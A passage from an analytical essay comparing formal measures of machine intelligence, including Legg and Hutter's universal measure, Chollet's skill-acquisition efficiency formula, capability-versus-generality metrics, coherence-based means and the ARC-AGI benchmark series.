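Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness built a practical version called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. Longer programs turn up less often in random sampling, so a plain average of the agent's rewards already gives simple environments more weight. They also ran each program with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

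They tested several learning programs, most of them on 10,000 sampled environments. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as expected, from lowest to highest: random play, an agent that only tracked the average reward for each action, three versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI. In shorter trials, the other agents kept their order but MC-AIXI did relatively worse, apparently because its complex model takes a long time to learn.

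The order also stayed the same after several small changes to the reference machine, such as giving it more symbols. This is mildly reassuring after Leike and Hutter's results, but Legg and Veness tried only one basic design. They had to discard programs that ran for too long, because there is no way to tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. For each environment, they also knew the length of only one program, which might not be the shortest. Almost 40 percent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and those with fewer than five produced nothing interesting. By about 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to the researchers.

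An older test, the C-test, avoids some of these problems by using letter sequences of known complexity. The test taker continues a sequence such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m) or the harder a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the answer is g). The test's measure of complexity includes running time, which makes it computable, though finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program still meant running more than two trillion programs. The test has given plausible results with people. However, the test taker cannot act or explore, so the test leaves out much of what Legg and Hutter wanted to measure.

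In another study, people did no better than a simple Q-learning program in small interactive environments of three, six or nine states. Legg and Veness suspect the environments had the kind of simple random structure that suits algorithms. This result is a good reason to doubt weights based only on simplicity, because the program could do almost nothing else that people can do.

*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) replaces the universal scope with a concrete, computable family of tasks that has an explicit level of difficulty and is based on combinations of rules. The paper objects that Legg and Hutter provide no such family. Difficulty depends on which rules the tester keeps out of training and how many. This makes generalisation measurable, but only within that family.

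### Environments that nobody can list or test

Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, raises the more basic problem that nobody can list every combination of environment and task, or measure ability in unseen environments. Chen's immediate target is a 2025 proposal by Gamez to add up a system's results over all "umwelts", the different environments in which an agent might find itself. But Chen makes the objection while discussing definitions based on adapting to environments, including Legg and Hutter's.

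The first half of the objection is weaker against Legg and Hutter, because a computer can in principle list all the environments in their scope. A tester can't test an agent in every one, but can use a sample. If scores run from 0 to 1, the average over 10,000 tasks drawn independently from a fixed distribution has a standard error of at most 0.005. Neither the agent nor the tester needs to have seen any of those tasks before.

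Sampling works only if the tester can draw from the right distribution. Legg and Veness defined their own distribution, so they could sample from it, except for the slow programs they discarded. Nobody has a complete list of the situations people or machines will meet in the real world, or knows how likely each one is. Chen is right that this leaves a bias between the test and reality, and a larger sample from the same test would not reduce it.

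## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills

Legg and Hutter's measure gives the highest possible score to a look-up table that collects all the rewards, no matter who filled in the table. Chollet designed his 2019 definition of intelligence to prevent this. His definition accounts for what a system knew beforehand and how much experience it needed to become skilled, so two systems with the same test scores can differ greatly in intelligence.

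### How developers can buy skill

Chollet argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill, either by building in the solution or by training it on so much data that hardly any new situation differs from the training examples.

*Future of AI*, a chapter in Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, gives the example of landing a rocket on the moon. A neural network might need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn which settings work. Engineers who understand the physics could work out a solution and succeed within a few attempts. Once both can land the rocket, their success rates no longer show which learned more efficiently.

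Developers can also add skills to a model one question at a time. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. The usual version of this trick question, with one kilo of each, had appeared many times in its training data. According to the same chapter, developers later patched that specific question, and more than 25,000 people work full time on correcting such failures. A model corrected in this way has gained a skill but is no better at acquiring the next one. The chapter's claim that language models are helpless with anything sufficiently new is now out of date, given GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games.

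### The ladder of generalisation

Generalisation means handling situations that differ from those a system has already met. Chollet describes four levels of it.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only situations fully specified in advance | A noughts-and-crosses program that has worked through every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task that vary in expected ways | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
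| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide category of related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | A person |

A system with only local generalisation can fail badly in unexpected situations. For instance, an image classifier may label a leopard-print sofa as a leopard. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a robot can make coffee in a home it has never entered. The robot has to find the coffee, the cups and the machine, and no programmer could list every arrangement in advance.

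Suppose a delivery robot encounters ice for the first time and switches to a walking routine that its developers wrote for ice. Chollet calls this system-centric generalisation, because the situation is new only to the robot. He wants to measure developer-aware generalisation, which also requires the situation to be new to the developers.

### The definition and the formula

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account priors, experience and how much generalisation the tasks require. With fewer subscripts than in the paper, the formula is:

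I = Avg [ ω × θ × Σ ( Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) ) ], averaged over every task T in the scope and summed over every curriculum C in Cur

- The scope is the set of tasks on which we want to measure the system.
- θ is the skill threshold, the score on task T that counts as good enough.
- ω is the task value, a subjective weight that also makes scores comparable when tasks use different scales.
- A curriculum, C, is the sequence of situations and feedback that the system meets while training on T. Cur contains the curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, and Pr(C) is the probability of each one.
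- GD is the generalisation difficulty of T for this system after curriculum C.
- P stands for priors, meaning the share of the solution that the system has before training.
- E stands for experience, meaning the relevant new information the system receives during training, measured on the same scale as P.

If no curriculum brings the system up to the threshold, Cur is empty and the task adds nothing to the score. Chollet also gives a version of the formula that uses the highest skill the system can reach instead of a fixed threshold.

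Chen objects that learning efficiency is not constant, so the student who learns faster up to 90 percent may learn more slowly after that. Chollet's formula ranks two such students at a given skill threshold, θ, but the ranking can change with the threshold. The fast starter may be ahead if θ is 85 percent and behind if it is 98 percent, so anyone who reports a ranking also needs to report θ.

### Generalisation difficulty, step by step

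Chollet measures difficulty, priors and experience by program length. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that produces s, the quantity that Legg and Hutter call K. H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that produces s given r as input. H(s | r) is small if r contains most of what is needed to write s.

Suppose a learner has to form English plurals. It trains only on regular nouns, such as "cat", "box" and "berry", but the test includes irregular ones, such as "mouse" and "child". The lengths below are invented.

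1. Find the shortest program that performs as well as possible on the training words. It contains the regular spelling rules and is 200 bits long.
2. Find the shortest program that reaches the threshold on the test words. It contains the same rules and a list of exceptions, and is 500 bits long.
3. Measure how much is needed to write the test program, given the training program. The rules carry over, so only the exceptions are missing, which take 300 bits.
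4. Divide this by the length of the test program. The generalisation difficulty is 300/500, or 0.6.

If the test contained only regular nouns, the training program would already pass, so the difficulty would be zero. If it asked for past tenses instead, the plural rules would hardly help, and the difficulty would be close to 1.

This calculation treats simplicity very differently from Legg and Hutter's measure, which rewards agents that prefer simple explanations. Under Chollet's formula, a task earns no credit if the simplest explanation of the training data also works on the test. That is reasonable when the explanation is easy to find, but the formula measures only how far apart two programs are and doesn't account for how hard either is to discover. Suppose a puzzle is to predict the next number in a long sequence that follows a short but obscure rule. Finding the rule may be very hard,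 yet the generalisation difficulty is zero, because the shortest program for the numbers shown also gives the next one.

### Two learners with the same score

The formula centres on a ratio, generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. In an illustrative case, a novice and a veteran reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The novice starts with priors of 0.1 and uses 0.2 of experience, which gives a ratio of 0.6/0.3, or 2. The veteran starts with priors of 0.5 and uses 0.7 of experience, which gives 0.6/1.2, or 0.5, so the novice is four times as efficient by this measure.

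The experienced learner's priors and experience add up to more than 1, even though each is measured as a share of one solution. This can happen because the formula counts a lesson whenever it would be informative to the system, so a lesson the learner forgets is counted again the next time.

The example uses the same difficulty for both learners, but the full formula adjusts it for each. Chollet measures how much of the test program is missing given both the training program and the system's initial state, so difficulty can't exceed 1 minus the priors. The old hand's difficulty would be at most 0.5, and the ratio at most about 0.42. Priors therefore lower the score by both reducing the numerator and increasing the denominator.

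The novice's total of 0.3 is also harder to achieve than it looks. If a deterministic system finds the shortest solution, nearly all the information in that solution must have come from its initial state or its training, because computation alone adds almost none. Its priors and experience must therefore add up to at least about 1. The novice can have a total of 0.3 only if it passes with some other program, from which the shortest solution is not easy to recover. Working out a great deal from a few clues therefore does little to raise a learner's score, because the formula counts whatever the clues imply as information received.

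### Quantities nobody can compute

In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) discusses Chollet's definition in an imagined conversation with a former student. He likes the emphasis on acquiring skills but finds the formalisation unconvincing. H, like Legg and Hutter's K, is uncomputable, and no program can even approximate it to within a fixed error.

He also shows that generalisation difficulty depends on the programming language. If the missing part of a solution takes 1 bit and the whole solution takes 100, the difficulty is 0.01. In another language, every program might need a million more bits. The lengths would then be 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, and the difficulty would be almost 1.

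This is a serious problem for short programs but a much smaller one for long programs. If the missing part takes 300,000 bits and the whole solution takes 500,000, changing each length by up to 100 bits changes the difficulty by less than 0.001. Legg and Hutter's weights are more sensitive to such changes, because they don't become steadier as programs get longer.

Researchers can approximate Kolmogorov complexity. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes a version restricted to programs that finish within fixed limits on time and memory. This version is computable, and as the limits rise, it falls towards the true value, to within a constant. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) instead estimates complexity from how well the best available methods can compress the data.

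Both approaches can overestimate a length, because a shorter program might exist that nobody has found. That is tolerable for a single length, but Chollet's formula subtracts some lengths and divides by others, so an overestimate can raise or lower the final score depending on where it occurs. Even with a very careful estimate, we therefore can't tell whether the true score is higher or lower.

Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues made an early attempt at a usable measure of this kind of intelligence in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (2021). They asked language models to turn English instructions into programs made of connected blocks, for tasks such as finding and playing a video or controlling a drone. They scored each program by comparing its structure with that of a reference program. They used the same comparison to measure a task's difficulty, based on how far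 its program was from its nearest neighbours in the training set.

This replaces an uncomputable quantity with an ordinary calculation. However, a correct program may lose marks because its structure differs from the reference. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues tried to limit this problem by restricting the available blocks. The method also requires knowing what was in the training set, which is rarely possible for a large commercial model.

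Game designers have also used program length to check whether two games are different enough. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the designers of its games asked whether one program could solve both games while being at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If each game has a 1,000-line solution and a single 900-line program solves both, the games are probably too similar. This is a practical way to check a set of tasks for novelty, and it doesn't require finding the shortest possible program.

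Gurevich concludes that program length can motivate Chollet's approach, but the approach doesn't really depend on it. This seems right. A tester can use the formula to decide which facts to record and which way each should affect the comparison, but nobody has used it to calculate the intelligence of a real system.

### The priors of a model trained on the internet

To measure a system's priors, we need to know how much of the solution it has at the start, which depends on when we say a person or a model starts learning. The online essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says that people don't really learn to drive in thirty hours, because they have already had about two decades of what AI developers would call pretraining. A seventeen-year-old has spent years judging distances and watching how other people move.

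The formula counts only relevant information, so a teenager's knowledge of the French Revolution doesn't affect their score for driving. It also adds priors and experience together, so starting the count earlier mostly moves information from priors to experience. For example, the pages about driving in a neural network's training data count as experience if we start with the blank network, and as priors if we start with the trained model. Either way, we have to estimate how much of the solution those pages contained, and nobody knows how to do this for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

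Chollet's practical answer is to choose tasks that require only a small set of priors that both people and machines can be expected to have. He uses core knowledge, the concepts that people are born with or acquire very early. These include the ideas that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals, as well as basic notions of geometry and number. ARC-AGI, the series of tests based on Chollet's definition, avoids language because a task written in English would disadvantage people who don't speak it and machines that haven't trained on it, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains.

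Even if a task requires few priors, a system may have more. The ARC Prize Foundation found a sign of this while testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gave the model puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or say which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the public versions of the puzzles do. This is strong evidence that the model had trained on material about ARC, though it doesn't show how much the material helped.

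Developers can go further by having a model generate new puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The Foundation says this loop could produce millions of puzzles, enough to reduce or even remove the need to adapt during the test. It believes something like this has happened, deliberately or not, with the first two versions of ARC-AGI. Each test puzzle would still be new, but the model would already have gained skill at that whole class of puzzle through training.

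### Losing marks for useful knowledge

Dividing by priors prevents a system from getting credit for a solution that somebody else built into it. ARC Prize argues that without this correction, a test would measure how cleverly the developers had encoded their knowledge. This is a good reason to discount a built-in chess strategy, but the formula also discounts knowledge that the system worked out for itself.

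Suppose a learner discovers a heuristic on one task and uses it on the next. On the second task, the heuristic counts as prior knowledge and lowers the learner's score. Yet building on earlier discoveries is much of what makes a system adaptable over time. A tester could treat the two tasks as one and measure from the start of the first, but then the score depends on where the tester draws the boundary.

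Correcting for priors can also reverse a ranking. If the old hand had needed only 0.1 of experience, its ratio would be 0.6/(0.5 + 0.1), or 1, which is still half the novice's score. Dividing by experience alone would put the old hand ahead, 6 to 3. Somebody choosing a system for unfamiliar work would probably prefer the old hand because it needs less further training, while a researcher comparing learning methods would have more reason to prefer the novice. A tester can serve both by reporting priors and experience separately.

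Chen raises the related objection that if intelligence is learning efficiency, it declines with age, since studies show that children are better at learning than adults. Chen thinks this clearly contradicts the ordinary meaning of the word. The contradiction is less clear than Chen suggests, because fluid intelligence does decline in later life. But the formula may exaggerate the decline, because it divides an adult's results by everything relevant the adult already knows.

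Chen also argues that the definition would rank AI far above people, since a machine can memorise hundreds of thousands of data points quickly. But the formula gives the opposite result, because it penalises systems for the information they need, not the time they take. A system that needs hundreds of thousands of informative examples scores badly even if it processes them in a minute.

Chollet's formula leaves out time, computation and energy, though he says that measures of intelligence could include them. The ARC-AGI-3 designers use the number of actions in a game as a single stand-in for data, time, computation and risk. Actions are easy to count, and counting them penalises blind trial and error. But the count is a poor measure of computation, because reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action. A system that thinks for an hour before each move can score the same as one that thinks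 for a second.

### A human bar on learning

Chollet argues that researchers should aim for "a specifically human-like form of intelligence" and compare their progress with human intelligence, although the formula does not refer to people and its scope could in principle contain tasks relevant only to an octopus. A measure of efficiency is meaningless without a scope, and a fair comparison between a person and a machine needs tasks that both can attempt and priors that both can have. He accepts that human intelligence is itself highly specialised and does not claim that human tasks cover all possible tasks.

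Goldfeder and colleagues base their charge of inconsistency on Chollet's remark that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense", which they consider a contradiction in terms. They also say that wording matters when it defines the goal of a whole field, because a goal modelled on people is too narrow. But their complaint is about the word "general", and every term in the formula keeps its meaning if we call the result "efficiency at learning the kinds of thing people learn". Their worry about narrowness is a reason to include more tasks in the scope.

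The computer scientist Leslie Valiant had a different doubt, telling Gurevich that Chollet does have a model, but that it isn't clear what real-world phenomenon it describes. Gurevich doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to acquiring skills efficiently, though he finds it hard to deny that this is one manifestation of it.

The ARC Prize Foundation bases its standard for AGI on Chollet's measure and defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This standard still requires human-level ability, but in learning instead of performance. A machine could meet it before learning to translate or keep accounts, as long as it could learn both as efficiently as people do. Doing both jobs perfectly would not be enough if the machine could learn nothing else.

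One advantage is that developers can't easily meet the standard by adding training data. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the comparison is with how much data an ordinary person needs for an unfamiliar puzzle, not with the best performance anyone can reach. It also warns that the definition may be too closely tied to one kind of abstract puzzle, in which case the test would measure a talent for those puzzles.

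A standard based on how well people learn may also be more stable than one based on how well they perform. The performance standard rises as societies teach their children more, but there is less reason to think that people's underlying ability to learn has changed as much.

The human-level bar still has other problems. Many people would fail it because they fall short of the average learner on at least one skill, in the same way that many people fall below the median on at least one ability. A machine that needed twice as much experience as a person to learn each skill would also fail, even though it could eventually learn everything people can.

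## Strength and evenness as separate measures

Chollet's formula averages over tasks, so a system that learns some hard tasks quickly but never learns certain easy ones can score the same as a system with no such gaps. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) propose distinguishing such systems by splitting general intelligence into two measures. Capability is how far a system gets up a scale of difficulty, and generality, their term for evenness, is how regularly it succeeds on the way up.

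Capability and generality can each be calculated from one individual's results. The g factor depends on who else takes the tests, so adding a thousand copies of one odd program to the sample could change it completely. The copies would not affect either measure for any other system, as long as the difficulty values don't come from the sample.

### Success against difficulty

Variation in a system's scores across tasks can be a misleading measure of evenness because it ignores how hard the tasks are. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary agents that take the same six tasks and both average 62.5 percent. One gets something right in every task, so its scores vary little, even though it gets every question in one subject wrong, including the easy ones. The other looks like the specialist because it fails two tasks completely, but those are the hard tasks.

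They therefore plot a curve of success against difficulty, and calculate everything from that curve:

- ψ(h) is the system's success rate on tasks of difficulty h.
- Capability is the area under the curve, Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.
- M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh, which is larger when the successes are on harder tasks.
- Spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²).
- Generality is Γ = 1/S.

If a system succeeds at everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing above it, M equals Ψ²/2, the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Replacing successes on easy tasks with the same number on harder ones leaves capability unchanged but increases M, so the spread grows.

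Suppose there are ten levels of difficulty, each one unit wide. Agent P succeeds at every task up to level 5 and none above. Agent Q succeeds at half the tasks at every level. Agent R succeeds only at the hard half.

| Agent | Succeeds at | Capability | M | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Every task in levels 1 to 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
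| Q | Half the tasks at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| R | Every task in levels 6 to 10 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

The normalised version runs from −1 to 1. It compares a system's spread with the spread of a flat curve and of the worst possible curve for the same capability.

Normalising matters because the raw figure overstates the generality of weak systems. The specialist from the first section, which passes one level-nine task out of a hundred, has a raw generality of 0.77 because it has too few successes for them to spread far. The well-stocked system, which passes seven tasks at every level, gets only 0.22. On the normalised scale, the specialist falls to −0.84 and the well-stocked system gets 0.

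Evenness makes a system predictable. If P has solved a level-four task, we know it can solve anything easier, whereas Q has a 50 percent chance on every task. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that a mean score can't predict performance when the mix of difficulties changes. P and Q both average 50 percent over the ten levels, but on a test of levels 1 to 5, P would score 100 percent and Q would still average 50.

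Dhar and colleagues adopt the success-by-difficulty curve but calculate spread from how far a system's successes lie from the average difficulty of those successes. Under their formula, R is exactly as general as P because its successes are just as tightly bunched. The 2021 formula measures evenness better because it penalises R for failing the easy tasks.

### Results for people, animals and AI systems

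Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measures to a wide range of existing and new test results. These are some of them:

| Test | Test takers | Source of the difficulty values | Mean normalised generality | Correlation between generality and capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting dots in a maze | 496 people | Layout of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Completing letter series | 48 people and 12 programs | Complexity of the series | 0.41 | 0.32 |
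| Recognising distorted images | People, macaques and neural networks | Amount of distortion | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | Number of odours | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 45 video games | 23 AI systems and a human reference | Ranking of the results | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | Ranking of the results | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate test battery | People, chimpanzees and orangutans | Results of a reference group | 0.91 | 0.14 |

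Most of the correlations are weak, so a system's strength is a poor predictor of its evenness. The exception is image recognition, where people were both the strongest and the most even. But those images covered a narrow range of difficulty, and the researchers suspect that the test's design produced much of the correlation.

They also examined Spearman's old hypothesis that g is weaker in more able groups. In terms of the new measures, this predicts that stronger individuals will be less even. They found hardly any sign of this.

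An individual can perform evenly across tasks even if the group has no strong general factor. In the maze test, no single factor explained more than 12.3 percent of the variation, yet some people solved nearly all the mazes up to a certain difficulty and almost none above it. About 13 percent of the participants did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones, perhaps because they used a strategy that suited only certain layouts.

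On the letter series, two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less even than most people. They solved some difficult series of that type and failed simple series of other types. But in the small interactive environments where simple learning programs had matched people's performance, the programs were more even than people.

The averages for different tests aren't comparable, partly because the difficulty values come from different sources. The averages are 0.74 or higher in the three tests where the researchers derived difficulty from test results, and 0.54 or lower in the four where it came from the task itself. For two of those three tests, the researchers derived difficulty from the same results they were grading, which probably makes any group look more even than it is.

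### Difficult for whom?

Evenness depends entirely on the scale of difficulty. If we reversed the ten-level scale, P and R would swap places even if all their answers stayed the same.

A less artificial example comes from 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues graded each flower's difficulty in two reasonable ways. The first was the share of its ten closest matches that belong to another species, and the second was the number of steps a decision tree needs to classify it. Stronger programs tended to be less even under the first measure (a correlation of −0.32) and slightly more even under the second (0.11). The most even program also differed between the two measures.

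The choice of difficulty scale matters much more when comparing people with machines, because their minds are so different. Walking is harder than chess for machines but easier for people, so a scale based on what is hard for one will tend to make the other look erratic.

Low evenness can also mean that the scale is wrong. In one experiment, rats had to tell new odours from ones they had smelled earlier, with up to 72 odours to remember. If their memories filled up, they should have done well up to some number of odours and badly after that, but most rats' performance barely changed as the number of odours grew. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that rats have a fixed memory capacity in this task. The rats' performance may have been perfectly regular on a different scale, such as how similar two odours were.

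One remedy is to base difficulty on the resources a task requires. The letter series came from the C-test, whose measure of complexity predicted reasonably well which series people would find hard. Nobody has such a measure for writing a contract or repairing a car.

A human scale is still the right one for some purposes. Someone who sees a machine solve a very hard problem will usually trust it with easy ones. The machine's evenness on the human scale measures how safe that trust is, whatever causes its mistakes.

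### Penalising weak areas

Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-ability score has no scale of difficulty running through it, but it raises a similar problem, because strong abilities can make up for missing ones. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati (2025) argues that they shouldn't, since abilities depend on one another. Poor working memory, for instance, limits reasoning. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a generalised mean:

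A(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and the exponent p sets how far a strength can offset a weakness. For a system with scores of 80 and 20, p = 1 gives the ordinary average (50). As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean (40). At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean (32), and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score (20).

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over p from −1 to 1 |
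|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The last column is the coherence-based measure, which puts GPT-5 about a quarter of the way to AGI instead of more than half. Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is a point higher than Hendrycks and colleagues' own total.

GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, and any geometric mean that includes a zero is zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The 16 for GPT-5 comes from using a millionth of full marks, whereas using one percent would give about 39. The middle of the scale therefore partly reflects a choice that was meant to be a technicality.

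Fourati also notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that these scores are closer to the model's 24 than to 58. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other.

The exponent can change the order of models as well as their scores. Fourati applies the same method to 17 benchmarks for four models from 2025. Calculating three of the means from the published benchmark scores gives:

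| Model | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 67.3 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 39.7 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 42.3 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 36.2 | 6.7 |

GPT-5.1 scores higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the ordinary average but lower on the other two. One reason is a large gap on a test of understanding computer screens, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 percent and Claude scored 36.2. The other is a gap of only 0.6 points on a very hard mathematics contest, where GPT-5.1 scored 1.0 percent and Claude scored 1.6. Closing that small gap would raise GPT-5.1's harmonic mean from 10.8 to 14.2.

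On a success-by-difficulty curve, failing at very hard mathematics shows the limit of a system's abilities rather than unevenness among them. The coherence-based measure doesn't distinguish this from failing at something easy, so it works best when all the scores use comparable standards, as those for the ten human-referenced abilities are meant to. The result also depends on how finely we divide the abilities. GPT-5's score of 70 percent for on-the-spot reasoning falls to about 5 percent if we take the geometric mean of its five component skills, because one of those skills scores zero.

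### Whether uneven minds can be put in one order

If changing the exponent can reverse the ranking of two models, perhaps there is no fact about which one is more intelligent overall. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that there usually is no such fact. They criticize what they call the linear model, which a summary on Schwitzgebel's blog illustrates with a ladder from nematodes through frogs, cats and apes to humans.

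Like Legg and Hutter, Chilson and Schwitzgebel tie general intelligence to success with many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. To turn this into one number, we would have to list all those kinds, weight them, and combine the results. Someone else could make equally plausible choices and get a very different number. Using human tasks as the standard doesn't avoid the problem. People can't detect electric fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation, and a dolphin that judged us less intelligent for this would be making the same mistake we make when we judge other minds by human tasks. The New Atlantis discusses an earlier version of the argument by the writer Kevin Kelly, who holds that it isn't really meaningful to ask whether a dog, a crow or a chimpanzee is the most intelligent.

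Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the ladder with a contrast between familiar and strange intelligence. The more an intelligence resembles ours, the more familiar it is, so dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is the strangest intelligence we have met. The resemblance can be in a system's behavior or in the internal processes that produce it.

A system can behave like a person without having human-like internal mechanisms. Centaur, for example, is a language model trained on more than ten million decisions that people made in psychology experiments, and it predicts such decisions well. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of one of these experiments without training them on it, and those models fit human behaviour comparably well. This undermines the idea that Centaur succeeds because it has acquired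 human-like mechanisms, though it doesn't rule such mechanisms out.

Strangeness affects how much we should infer from a bizarre mistake. If intelligence were a single quantity, mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle would put an image classifier far below a toddler. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. They cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that classifiers fooled by altered images were responding consistently to features that people can't see. They also caution that a high score on an IQ test doesn't establish broad ability. They are right about single cases, but a long list of easy tasks that a system fails lets us estimate how often it will fail its users.

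The usual reply to the argument is that many useful words cover several dimensions. A cargo ship is larger than a person, even though "larger" can refer to height, weight or volume. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a post on the AGI Friday newsletter, borrows a parody in which a sceptic denies that machines could ever be larger than people because the word has these different meanings.

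The ship is an easy case because it is better on every dimension. Philosophers call the principle behind this ranking Strong Pareto. Hedden and Muñoz's *Dimensions of Value* states it for value, where one thing is better overall if it is better in one respect and at least as good in all the others. Applied to abilities, the principle gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4 because it equals or outperforms it on all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities, so no choice of positive weights could reverse their order.

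A partial order can leave many pairs unranked. The principle ranks only one of the six pairs of models, placing Gemini 3 Pro above Gemini 2.5 Pro because it scores higher on all 17 benchmarks. Applied strictly, it leaves Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 unranked, because Gemini 3 Pro leads on 16 benchmarks but trails by a tenth of a percentage point on the other, a coding test.

To go further we need to compare amounts of each ability. Suppose agents A, B and C rank in that order for memory, B, C, A for reasoning and C, A, B for vision. If each ability gets one vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method that uses only the separate rankings can always produce a consistent overall ranking and also meet a few reasonable conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) presents the problem as how to combine people's preferences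 into one collective ordering.

In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) adapt this result to words whose application depends on several dimensions. One response is to accept that some pairs of agents can't be ranked. Another is to add up the weighted differences between the agents on each dimension. With this method, if the benchmarks other than the coding test share their weight equally, Gemini 3 Pro beats GPT-5.1 unless the coding test gets more than 99 percent of the total weight. Hardly anyone would choose such weights, so it is reasonable to call Gemini 3 Pro the stronger model on this set of tests. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much closer, and anyone who ranks them should say which weights they used.

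The newsletter post also relies on weighting some abilities above others. It proposes that AGI arrives when we can no longer find any way in which AI is less capable than people, but it acknowledges that adult humans don't beat chimpanzees at everything. It treats the ability to reshape the world, which humans have and chimpanzees lack, as what matters. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped with the argument, expects even very capable systems to do some things that look incredibly dumb.

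Strange inner workings needn't prevent any of these comparisons. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) observes that we can compare a radically non-human system with people on dimensions such as planning and learning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call general intelligence a matter of degree, relative to the goals and environments of interest. They object to treating a single scale as valid for every purpose, but a graded notion of intelligence doesn't require such a scale.

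### The same curve with and without learning

None of these measures shows how a system acquired its abilities. Evenness describes performance at one moment, so a system can be perfectly even without being adaptable. After ten hours of practice on each task, the imagined quick learner passes everything up to level six, which gives it a capability of 6 and perfect evenness. A system whose developers had given it a solution to each of those sixty tasks would have the same curve, even if it could never learn anything else.

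Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested only abilities that their subjects already had. They think the approach could extend to learning, but that a task's difficulty would then have to depend on how much training and help a system gets and on which other skills the task requires. For example, an animal has to recognise food before it can learn to search for it. Working out these dependencies for a broad set of tasks would take years of research.

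A simpler step is to draw the curve twice, at the first attempt and after a fixed amount of practice. The quick learner's capability, counted in passes, rises from 0 to 6. The well-stocked system's capability is 7 both times, and its two curves are identical.

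## Tests with unknown rules: the ARC-AGI series

The ARC-AGI tests measure learning by withholding the rules from the test taker. Chollet published the first one, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019 with his definition of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, has since added two harder versions. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, uses games instead of puzzles. The best AI score on it rose from under 1 percent in March 2026 to 100 percent in December.

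### The grid puzzles

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, such as filling every closed shape with red.

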